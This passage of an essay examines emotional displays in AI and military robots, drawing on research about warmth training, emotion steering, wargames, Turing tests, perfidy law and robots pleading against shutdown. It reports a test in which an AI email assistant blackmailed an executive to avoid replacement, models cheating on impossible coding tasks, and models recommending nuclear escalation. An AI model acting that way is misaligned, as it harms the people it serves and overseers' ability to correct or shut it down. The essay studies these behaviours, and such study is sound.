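They collected 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy and validation, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on four sets of questions.

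| Questions about | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's headline figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests.

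Extra training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on general knowledge tests. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

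An emotional display is harder to separate from an internal variable in a language model than in the patrol drone. The drone's loudspeaker and targeting software are separate, while a language model produces both its tone and its answer with one network. Training the model to sound kinder may therefore also change what it recommends.

An officer who has lost two soldiers might ask a model for advice and add that the men on the roof are surely armed. That combines sadness with a belief that may be false, and a warm model could be more likely to agree. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and their questions had clear right answers, which questions in a war zone often don't. The danger is still plausible, because warmth training teaches a model to be kind to the person typing, and the people on the roof aren't in the conversation.

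### Emotions inside a language model

A language model can also develop something like an internal variable for an emotion without anyone designing it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such variables in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded the activity inside its network as it processed the stories, and averaged the results for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of each one, such as desperation. They could strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model was working, a technique called steering.

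In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation and fell to zero when they strengthened the one for calm. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, notes that this was an early version of the model and that the released one rarely blackmails anyone.

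Cheating changed similarly. On programming tasks with impossible requirements, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers strongly suppressed desperation and in about 70% when they boosted it by the same amount.

These results give some support to Arkin's idea that a machine should lack the emotions that drive soldiers to atrocities. But they also show why simply removing distress is a poor plan. When the researchers suppressed nervousness, the model blackmailed more often and justified it calmly, with few moral reservations. Renic and Schwarz's warning about dispassionate killing also applies, since unease apparently helped restrain the model.

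Strengthening the pattern for "loving" made the model more likely to go along with a user's delusions, and weakening it made the model harsher. This fits what Ibrahim and colleagues found by a different method.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found patterns for "guilty", "remorseful" and "compassionate", but their main experiments on misconduct concern desperation, calm, anger and nervousness. So it remains unclear whether more guilt would make a model behave better. It might not last long enough to help. The patterns mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, and they respond to any character's emotions, including those of people the model is reading about. Guilt that faded by the next paragraph would do little to restrain a weapon. (The ethical adaptor avoids this problem by simply storing a number.)

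Results from other models are less consistent. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models towards six emotions, none of them guilt, in games that included the prisoner's dilemma and an escalating auction. The models' choices changed, but the changes were often unstable and sometimes went in the opposite direction from people's. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used a gambling task and found that emotion had no significant long-run effect on average, though anger made models less sensitive to penalties, which would be a problem in a weapon whose restraint depends on a penalty.

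Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, included guilt among the emotions they used to steer models. Some of the side effects they reported were surprising. Joy made models easier to mislead with false information and less careful about privacy. Anger predictably made them more toxic, but also better at keeping secrets. An engineer who adds guilt to a model should test for similarly unexpected effects.

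### Military simulations without guilt

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what a language model does in a simulated military decision when told to show empathy or guilt, though several studies come close.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a wargame in which a small model played eight nations for 14 simulated days. Every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The researchers then tried simple ways to reduce the model's escalation.

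| Change | Reduction in average escalation |
|---|---|
| Adding 50 words of advice from research on escalation | 8% |
| Asking the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 28% |
| Removing nearly all randomness from the model's choices | 48% |
| Asking the model to think about how to de-escalate | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, and it didn't mention emotion. To justify the extra complication, a guilt instruction would have to work better than that one and better than reducing randomness, which has no moral content. The experiment had only ten runs for each change. It also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well.

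*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that framing a crisis over Greenland in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. This framing is closer to an appeal to conscience, but it is still an appeal to rules.

Other studies suggest that a single good result from a guilt instruction would prove little. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, with variations, and asked every question five times. On questions about escalation, models gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers involved threatening or using nuclear weapons, and adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised that share for three models. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*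 (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

Role-play may not help much either. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared expert human players of a wargame with simulated ones and found that the simulations couldn't account for players' backgrounds and personal preferences. Telling a model to act as a compassionate colonel might therefore affect its wording more than the orders it gives. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played 21 simulated nuclear crises and sometimes became less aggressive, but they never chose a concession.

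Most of these simulations concern what nations do in a crisis rather than whether a drone should fire at a truck. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is more relevant because it tests models on targeting decisions with legal and moral consequences for civilians. A useful experiment would run scenarios like these many times with a guilt instruction, with a plain rule against harming civilians, and with no added instruction, then count the simulated civilian deaths in each condition. It would also need newer models, since all of these studies predate the strongest ones now available.

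### An enemy is not a partner

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players can gain from cooperating, and they expect to meet again. The cyclist whom the patrol drone kills beside the truck isn't a player, because she had nothing to offer the drone and can't respond in the next round. Opposing armies are more like players, since they meet repeatedly and sometimes both gain from restraint, as when they exchange prisoners. The game is therefore a better guide to how armies treat captives than to how they treat bystanders.

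Social guilt, the kind that did best in the simulations, would be a bad rule for a weapon because it restrains an agent only towards partners who also show guilt. A drone that followed it could stop sparing wounded soldiers because their army had shown no remorse, but the laws of war protect the wounded regardless of what their side has done.

Non-social guilt is closer to what the law requires, but an enemy could exploit it, for instance by hiding among civilians. In simulations where every agent played every other agent, this guilt died out because agents copied whoever scored best. A drone's software changes only when people change it, and an army can decide to keep a restraint that puts it at a disadvantage. Simulations of guilt can't show whether it would do so while losing a war, because that depends on the army.

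Language models have a different limitation, in that their emotional language need not match what they do. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened desperation in a model during a programming test, it cheated more, yet its written reasoning sometimes showed no sign of emotion. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found mismatches even between two kinds of text. One method of steering a small model made 73% of its open-ended answers express the intended emotion, but when asked to pick its current emotion from a list, the model chose that emotion less than 2% of the time. When simply told to express the emotion, it picked the right one every time, which mainly shows that it follows instructions.

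If a language model on a drone writes "I deeply regret the loss of life" in its report on a strike, its operator learns very little about how the model will act in the next strike. To find out whether the model's behavior has changed, someone would have to give it the same scene again and see whether it still recommends firing.

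## Whether imitation makes agents harder to identify

People who meet an artificial agent may be unable to tell whether it is a machine, whose side it is on, or who directs it. Critics of imitated emotion mostly worry that people will mistake a machine for a human. In a war, knowing whose side the agent is on and who directs it can matter more. A villager needs to know whether the drone overhead belongs to the army that has been shelling her, and a court may later need to know who sent it.

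### What an emotion can hide

The patrol drone in the earlier example is plainly a machine, and a villager underneath it can hear its motors. She may not know which army launched it, since both sides in a war can buy the same commercial quadcopter. She also can't tell whether a pilot is watching her or the link has dropped and the software is operating alone, so if she waves a white cloth, she won't know whether a person sees it.

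A guilt variable doesn't make a drone harder to identify. It changes when the drone fires, but not the drone's shape, markings or the records of who launched it. At most, the drone's hesitation might lead observers to think a person is deciding whether to fire, but a rule requiring more certainty would produce the same pause.

An emotional display can help hide that an agent is artificial, because a voice on the radio that sounds sorry about the dead suggests a human speaker. It can also help disguise which side the agent is on, because an agent that mourns the town's dead in the local dialect sounds like a neighbour. And if an online account has a name, a life story and a dead brother, people are less likely to ask which military unit runs it. In these last two cases, the accent and the false name disguise the agent more than the emotion does, as they always have for human spies.

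Not every display imitates a person, however. Lim and Yalçin describe a robot that signals a low battery with a blinking red light. A drone could signal that it had disabled its weapons in much the same way. They also mention the theorist Sherry Turkle's strong opposition to machines that put on an emotional façade, and a red light isn't one. (An army might still object to telling the enemy that its drone can't shoot.)

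### Rules against passing for human

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together roboticists, lawyers, artists and social scientists, who drafted five rules for designers, sellers and users of robots. Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published the rules in *Principles of robotics* (2017). Rule 4 requires a robot's "machine nature" to be transparent and forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users. The version for general readers forbids using the "illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit these users.

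The drafters were thinking of toys and companion robots. They worried that a manufacturer could wait until a lonely customer had become attached to a robot, then say that the robot had needs that cost money. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics present were strikingly unanimous that robots' greatest moral hazard was their charisma and people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines.

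The commentary on Rule 4 allows a robot to give the impression of real intelligence, and says this is sometimes desirable, as long as anyone who owns or interacts with the robot can find out what it really is. The drafters found this rule the hardest of the five to phrase, and *Vulnerable users* (2017) questions whether it is correct about what robots are and how people relate to them. The phrase "vulnerable users" doesn't suit war well, because the villager isn't using the drone. The commentary's "anyone who interacts" describes her better, though she has no practical way to look up the drone.

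The rules deal separately with who directs a robot. Under Rule 5, it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, and the commentary suggests a public register like the one Britain keeps for cars. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) proposes making the rules binding and having a national or international authority register a legal custodian for every autonomous robot. An army would not publish a list that let the enemy look up its drone crews, but it could keep one for investigators to open later. Rule 1 allows robots designed to kill when national security requires them. Rules 4 and 5 have no such exception, although the drafters don't discuss how either would work for a weapon.

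The computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a stricter and simpler law in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015). The name refers to the nineteenth-century British rule that a person carrying a red flag had to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. Walsh's law has two parts:

1. Nobody should design an autonomous system to act in a way that makes people likely to think a human is involved.
2. An autonomous system should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent.

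The first part of Walsh's law addresses deliberate disguise, and the second addresses accidental confusion. His main example is the self-driving car, which might flash a magenta light while driving itself and broadcast its position, speed and autonomy to nearby vehicles. Other drivers would benefit because they could count on it to stop at a changing traffic light. A military drone that broadcast its position would soon be shot down, so only a much weaker version of the law could apply to military drones. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) points out that Walsh's law also conflicts with Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, which challenges engineers to build a machine that people mistake for a human.

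In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed that robots and AI should not counterfeit humanity, and that they must indicate who created, controls and owns them. It is sensible to require both, because an intelligence service can disclose that an agent is a machine and still hide that it runs the agent.

In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, "The Problem With Counterfeit People", the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that making fake people should be a crime, as making fake money is, and so should passing them on. He thought the damage would spread beyond the people who were fooled. If nobody can be sure that the person they are talking to exists, people may stop trusting one another enough to govern themselves. He hoped for a technical marker like the pattern on banknotes that stops photocopiers from copying them.

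*Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) argues that designing a machine to respond deceptively, as imitation requires, undermines a more accountable and systematic approach to its design. This problem concerns engineers more than the public, and it could arise with a weapon if its engineers judged its moral software by how much it sounded like a decent soldier.

### Whether people can tell

Dennett's fear depends on machines being able to pass for people, and in short text conversations they can. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run a series of Turing tests, in which people chat by text and judge whether their partner is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that in a public online version, the best set-up of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games and real people passed in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human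 in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a later, controlled version with five-minute conversations. Participants took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, real humans 67%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22%.

In those tests, each judge assessed one partner at a time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's harder format, in which an interrogator talks to a human and a machine at once and must say which is the human. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each game lasted up to five minutes, on a split screen designed to look like a messaging app. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human over 1,023 games. Random guessing would give 50%.

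| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, interrogators judged it to be human more often than they did the actual humans. The researchers told all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, with or without a persona. The persona added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and this roughly doubled how often GPT-4.5 passed for human. So whether this model passed depended heavily on its operators' instructions, and a rule against disguise can target such instructions.

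The persona wasn't about guilt or compassion, so the test doesn't show that emotional displays fooled people. But in half of the games, interrogators asked about things like opinions, feelings, humour and experiences, and asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine. Saying something bizarre, or telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions, worked best, though few interrogators tried either. In the 2023 test, 27% of verdicts were based mainly on social and emotional traits and 35% on linguistic style. People treat expressions of feeling as evidence that they are talking to a human, and a language model can easily produce such expressions.

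Experience with language models may not help people much in spotting them either. In 2023, participants who knew more about the models were better at spotting them, but in 2025 neither knowledge of the technology nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference across the two groups.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), which reviews all three experiments, points out that they used only text, lasted minutes and relied on judges who were strangers to their partners. A model that passes as an invented student hasn't been shown to pass as a particular person. This matters for who directs an agent, because a fake order from a battalion commander has to fool officers who know how she writes. But the judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine. A soldier who gets a message from a stranger has no such warning and no human to compare the sender with, so he may do worse. The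 models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4.5.

### What disclosure costs

Disclosing that an agent is artificial can have drawbacks even when nobody means any harm. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) had nearly 700 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some against a person and others against a bot that learned as it played. The researchers told some participants in each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

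People cooperated more with bots that passed as human than with real humans. When participants knew they were playing a bot, they cooperated less and the bots' advantage disappeared. Their cooperation didn't recover in later rounds, even though the bot kept cooperating.

This is the best evidence against a strict duty to disclose, because in this game the deception helps the people deceived. Both players earn more when they cooperate, so the participants who were told the truth ended up worse off. The same argument could apply to an agent that arranges local ceasefires or persuades a trapped soldier to surrender. If the soldier would trust a human voice but not a synthetic one, telling him that he is talking to a machine might get him killed.

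But a study of points in an online game, run before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, is weak evidence about what a soldier would do. It also didn't measure what happens after people discover the deception. An army that used a fake human to get soldiers to surrender would find the next group harder to convince. A soldier deciding whether to surrender mainly needs to know whether the promise will be kept. A machine can state that it is relaying an offer from a named unit, and a human officer can take responsibility for keeping it. Ruslan Anitin, the Russian soldier who surrendered near Bakhmut, followed a drone that was not presented as a person.

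Some objections to strict disclosure are more practical. People already know that a quadcopter is a machine, so telling them would be pointless. Walsh concedes that in some situations it might be beneficial for people to mistake an autonomous system for something else, and that the law would need a precise definition of an autonomous system. That definition would be hard to write for drones with terminal guidance. An honest label would have to change in mid-flight when the software took over from the pilot, and a villager would have no time to act on the change.

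### Perfidy and lawful ruses

Soldiers deceive each other all the time, and the law of war allows most of it. What it forbids is perfidy, which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines by what the deceiver gets an enemy to believe. The forbidden act has three elements:

1. Someone leads an enemy to believe that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else.
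2. The deceiver intends to betray that belief.
3. The deceiver kills, injures or captures the enemy by means of it.

The article's examples are pretending to surrender or to want to negotiate under a white flag, pretending to be wounded or sick, pretending to be a civilian, and pretending to belong to the United Nations or a neutral country.

Ruses are lawful. They mislead an enemy, or tempt him into recklessness, without exploiting his trust in a legal protection. Article 37 gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A drone could be used for a ruse by playing the sound of tank engines to make a weak position seem strong. But if it plays a wounded man's groans so that an enemy patrol comes to help and a sniper can shoot them, that is very probably perfidy.

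The distinction between fake tanks and fake surrenders is practical, because an army fooled by fake surrenders learns to shoot people who are trying to surrender, while one fooled by fake tanks only learns to check for them.

Under Article 37, whether a deception is lawful doesn't depend on whether the deceiver seems human. Suppose an AI on the radio passes for an enemy staff officer and gives a false time for an attack. It has hidden its nature, its side and its director, yet this may still be lawful misinformation. Suppose instead that it announces that it is a machine, sounds regretful about the dead, and offers a truce so that its army can ambush the delegation. That is perfidy, even though it was honest about being a machine. The law of war therefore gives only partial support to the campaign against counterfeit people, because it protects a few signals that soldiers have to be able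 to trust and lets armies lie about nearly everything else.

### Reports of drones playing recorded cries

In April 2024 residents of the Nuseirat refugee camp in central Gaza said that Israeli quadcopters had played recordings of crying babies and of women calling for help, then fired at people who came out. The first prominent account was Middle East Eye's *Israeli drones lure Palestinians with crying children recordings then shoot them*. Maha Hussaini, who wrote it, also works for Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, a Geneva-based group that issued its own statement, which The New Arab's *Israeli army broadcasts baby cries and women screaming* (2024) reported the next day. The two articles therefore came largely from one source and are not fully independent confirmations.

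Snopes (2024), a fact-checking site, investigated two weeks later and could neither confirm the story nor rule it out. It traced the claim to a few witnesses and one video. Hussaini told Snopes that she had interviewed at least five people at the camp, and that many others had spoken to her but were afraid to go on record. One of the two witnesses she quoted by name had heard the cries but stayed indoors because people were already warning one another online. Snopes noted that armies have long accused their enemies of using crying babies as bait. It rejected the argument that Israel couldn't have done this, pointing out that Israeli companies make armed quadcopters that fly at night.

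Al Majalla later interviewed residents of Nuseirat and the nearby Bureij camp for *Sounds of screams and barks*. One said that drones had bombed or shot young men who went to see what was wrong. NDTV's *Israeli Drones Use Sounds Of Crying Babies To Lure Palestinians* (2024) relayed Al Jazeera interviews that described a neighbour being shot in the head after going out to help. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Arabic spox. slams Al Jazeera over claim army targets Gazans*, the Israeli army's Arabic-language spokesman, Avichay Adraee, replied that the allegations had no "logical basis or evidence" and that such a tactic would violate the army's moral code.

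In Ara's *Drones emitting baby cries* (2025), a resident of northern Gaza said a drone played a woman's scream and then shot at the neighbours who came out. Hussaini had by then recorded a drone playing a baby's cry outside her home in Gaza City. In June 2026 a paramedic in southern Lebanon told Chamseddine that he had heard a quadcopter over his village playing a child's screams for help (*In South Lebanon, Israeli Drones Use the Sound of Crying Children*). On other nights the sound had been an ambulance, a woman's voice or the Quran. He thought the aim was partly to frighten the remaining residents into leaving, and perhaps also to draw out fighters and identify them.

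Drones probably did play the sounds, since so many people in different places have now described them. The more serious claim, that operators used the sounds to lure people out and shoot them, still rests on testimony. *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) points out that Israel keeps foreign journalists and independent investigators out of Gaza. The lack of outside confirmation therefore isn't a good reason to dismiss the claim.

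A report by the UN Commission of Inquiry makes the shootings more believable, though it doesn't establish that a lure was used. *The essence of childhood has been destroyed* (2026) concluded that Israeli forces had shot at Palestinian children's vital organs with precision weapons, including quadcopters. It named a quadcopter unit that may be responsible for shooting a ten-day-old boy on 12 April 2024, two days before the first posts about Nuseirat. Israel didn't respond to the commission's requests for information.

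None of this needed artificial intelligence. Syed and colleagues describe these quadcopters as weapons that one soldier launches and operates, and a recording of a baby is a crude emotional display. It imitates distress rather than guilt or empathy, and it works by exploiting the listener's empathy. It also shows that a drone with no face can hide what it is, because in the dark people hear what sounds like a child before they hear the motors.

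The damage also extends to people who stay inside. One Gaza resident told Euro-Med that he no longer dares to go out when he hears screams, so a child who really is hurt may get no help.

The Israeli army made a similar accusation in December 2023, saying that its soldiers were hearing recordings of weeping and of people speaking Hebrew, which commanders believed were traps set by Hamas. Snopes describes that claim as equally unverified. One officer told the *Washington Post* that his unit had heard recorded crying in a building and couldn't find the source, and the army then destroyed the building. That same month Israeli soldiers killed three Israeli hostages by mistake, and some analysts thought fear of such traps might have contributed. If so, the belief that cries were bait contributed to the hostages' deaths, whether or not Hamas had played any recordings.

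### When feigned distress is unlawful

Suppose a drone plays a child's cry, an enemy fighter comes out to help, and the operator shoots him. The cry makes it seem that a civilian is present, and pretending to be a civilian is one of Article 37's examples of perfidy. The fighter lowers his guard because he believes he has found someone he must not harm.

The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval war by a group of experts, treats attacking while feigning distress as perfidy and gives a false distress signal as an example. The manual isn't binding, and an anonymous cry in an alley is less formal than a mayday call, but faking either one in order to attack is the same betrayal. An army's lawyer could answer that the cry was an ordinary ruse, which only tempted the man who heard it into recklessness, because no rule required him to leave cover, but this argument seems too clever.

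If the person who comes out is a civilian, deliberately attacking them is a war crime whether or not anyone tricked them first. Lawyers can argue about whether Article 37 covers civilians, because it uses the word "adversary", but a prosecutor wouldn't need to rely on it.

Article 37 is breached only if someone is killed, injured or captured, so a drone that plays cries only to see who comes to the window might not breach it. Article 51 of the same protocol could still apply, since it forbids acts or threats of violence meant mainly to spread terror among civilians. Whether a recorded scream counts as a threat of violence probably depends on whether the drone is armed and whether similar drones have fired before.

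Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, but the 1907 Hague Regulations already prohibit killing enemies treacherously, and the ban on killing by perfidy is generally accepted as binding on every state.

Feigned guilt or compassion could break the same rules. Saying "I'm sorry, I won't hurt you, come out with your hands up" is perfidy if the operator means to shoot the man who obeys. Shooting him after he has surrendered is a crime even without the deception. An insincere apology after a strike is not perfidy, because nobody relies on it for protection.

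Autonomy would make perfidy harder to attribute, because perfidy requires intent. If a soldier loads the recording, the intent is his. But suppose engineers train an agent to make enemy fighters leave cover, and it learns by trial and error that crying works. Nobody planned to betray anyone, and the agent has no intentions that a court would recognise. Sparrow's question about who can answer for a machine's crime then arises even when people chose the weapon's targets. The remedy is to forbid the agent in advance from using distress calls, offers of surrender or truce signals unless a human has authorised them.

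### The European duty to disclose

The European Union has turned part of the principle against counterfeit people into law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Providers need not give it if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the system is an AI, and the Act exempts some systems that the law authorises for detecting and investigating crime.

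This resembles the second part of Walsh's law but makes an exception for obvious cases. It is weaker than the first part because a companion app may still act as human as its designers want after disclosing what it is.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A company that sells a sympathetic chatbot to the public in Europe must tell users that it is a machine, but the Act does not require this of an army that adapts the same model to befriend enemy soldiers. The exemption is limited a little because a system that also has civilian uses remains covered for those uses. Still, the Act does not protect the people whom an army is trying to find or kill, who have the most to lose from a machine that passes as human.

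### A drone, a talking robot and an online agent

The objection that imitation hides what an agent is barely applies to a faceless drone with a guilt variable. Everyone can see that the drone is a machine, and the variable doesn't change its markings or its chain of command. A sealed record of who launched each drone would do more for identification than removing the variable, and a signal showing whether a pilot is watching might also help.

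The objection is stronger against a robot that talks. In daylight its body gives it away, but over a radio, through a door or in the dark there may be only the voice. Since the law already covers its worst uses, the sensible course is to restrict what it may say. It should identify itself as a machine and name the force it speaks for whenever it asks someone to surrender, negotiate or come out, and it should never imitate a person in distress. A calm voice is harmless enough and may help to prevent panic. "I feel terrible about your son" is not harmless, because it suggests that somebody is there to feel it. (Whether such a voice also affects the robot's own operators is a separate question, as is the principle that diplomats have adopted against anthropomorphising weapons.)

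An online agent is the most troubling of the three. It has no body, so the Turing tests apply to it fairly directly, and one operator can run thousands of copies. An agent that poses as a grieving mother from the next village can ask where the soldiers are sleeping. Its feigned grief hides that it is a machine, makes it seem to be on the listener's side, and discourages questions about who sent it. If it collects information about troops, this may be an ordinary ruse. Human spies have done the same for centuries, but not in such numbers. After meeting a few hundred of these agents, people in a town may stop answering real grieving mothers.

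## Experiments on whether emotional displays weaken human control

A display of emotion can also affect the people in charge of the machine. An operator who feels sorry for a drone might be slow to switch it off or avoid sending it somewhere dangerous. After hearing it apologise, she might trust its next target identification too much. If it kills the wrong person, the public might blame the drone because it sounds guilty and forget about its commander.

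Researchers have tested parts of all this, mostly on students and online volunteers, and with machines that carried no weapons.

### Switching off a robot that objects

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes each with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with the robot and played a question-and-answer game, while a hidden experimenter chose its replies. The robot was chatty with some participants, joking that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and just recorded the answers of the others.

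Each participant then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who left it on | 13 of 43 | 1 of 42 |
| Average delay among those who switched it off | 10.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

Some people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. But pity explains only part of the difference, because others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had been free to choose.

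Chattiness made no significant difference to whether people switched the robot off. People took longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a businesslike robot suddenly said it was scared, compared with 6.2 seconds when a chatty robot objected. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that the businesslike robot's objection clashed with the impression people had already formed of it. The delays in that group varied widely, though, so a few very slow people may account for much of the gap.

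The objection mainly slowed people who had few negative feelings about robots. This matters for armies, which probably don't recruit many drone operators who dislike drones. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel another 100 metres if its operator took five seconds longer to stop it.

But nothing bad happened if a participant left Nao on, and nobody had told them to switch it off. People behave differently under instruction. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the victim. The robot begged participants to stop, and many felt uncomfortable, but when the experimenter urged them on, all of them gave it the maximum shock, compared with 40% in the comparable version with a human victim. In another experiment, everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled while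 doing it.

A soldier ordered to shut down a drone is more like the people with the hammer than the students with Nao. The danger is greater when the decision is left to the operator, who may have to judge alone and within seconds whether the drone is about to make a mistake.

### A robot that pleads against an order

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz ran a similar experiment in 2014, in which Nao objected to an order. The robot put the last can on a tower of aluminium cans and expressed pride in the tower. The participant then had to order it to knock down at least one of three towers, and had been told that knocking down more would be better.

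If the participant chose the robot's own tower, the robot protested that it had only just built it. At the second order it said it had worked really hard. At the third it knelt, put its head in its hands and sobbed, and at the fourth it shuffled over and obeyed. About half of the participants spared the tower, but none spared it when the robot didn't protest.

Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, then tested whether the voice was responsible by comparing 21 students who heard the robot speak with 21 who read the same words on a laptop. Eight of the students who heard the protest spared the tower, compared with 11 of those who read it, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper nevertheless suggests that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, the opposite of what these counts show.

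The robot's body doesn't seem to matter much either. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) found no significant difference between a small humanoid and a robot that didn't look human. Studies of this size can miss moderate effects, but together they suggest that a drone without a face could influence its operator with a line of text.

Half of the participants gave way, but they had almost nothing to lose by sparing a tower of cans. Probably far fewer would give way if soldiers' lives depended on the order. The robot also stayed under control throughout, since it obeyed anyone who insisted.

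People gave way to the robot in both sets of experiments, but the consequences would be very different with a weapon. An operator who hesitates because a drone pleads against being switched off leaves a dangerous machine running, while one who hesitates because it pleads against firing has time to notice the woman on the bicycle. A designer could let the drone plead against firing but not against being switched off.

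### Soldiers and the robots they lose

Bomb-disposal teams already work with robots that they may have to sacrifice. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 members of US military bomb-disposal teams about the remote-controlled robots they used to inspect and disarm explosives.

Many of the bomb disposal personnel had named their robots. Brady, an Army sergeant, called his Elly and coaxed her along while he took bombs apart. Another team called theirs Danielle, because the junior man slept beside it in the truck and joked about having a woman to cuddle. When a bomb destroyed one airman's robot, his colleagues put up a sign, written as if from the robot, asking why he had killed it. Jed, a Navy team leader, called his robot a "poor little fella" and said he felt angry and a little melancholy, but mostly relieved that the explosion had hit the robot and not his team.

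Not everyone was fond of the robots. Aaron, an Army sergeant whose robots kept losing their radio link and spinning in circles, said he mostly felt anger and frustration towards them.

The soldiers told Carpenter that danger to a robot didn't affect their decisions. This is believable, because the alternative was usually to send a person in a bomb suit. Brady did admit that he had a reason to keep one particular robot out of danger, because after four months he knew its quirks and would have to learn a new one's. Someone might have the same reason to protect any familiar tool.

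Still, these are soldiers' accounts of their own judgement, and Carpenter didn't observe any missions. Few professionals would tell an interviewer that they had risked a colleague to save a machine. Carpenter herself remained worried. In Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a University of Washington article about the research, she says that attachment to something will affect a person's decisions, and that robots that look like people or animals could make soldiers hesitate. Her interviews can't show whether such robots would, because the ones the soldiers used looked like neither people nor animals.

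In one much-repeated story, an officer takes pity on a machine. New Atlas' *The inhumane treatment of robots* (2007), crediting the *Washington Post*, reports that the roboticist Mark Tilden was demonstrating a robot, shaped like a stick insect and about five feet long, that cleared mines by stepping on them. It lost a leg each time and limped on. When it had one leg left, an Army colonel ordered a stop and called the test inhumane.

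Tilden's robot had no face or emotional display, but its limp was enough to make the colonel pity it and stop the demonstration. Stopping a demonstration put nobody in danger, and he might have let the robot carry on if his own troops had been about to cross the field. The story also runs against the usual fear that pity for a machine weakens human control, since the colonel's pity made him stop it sooner.

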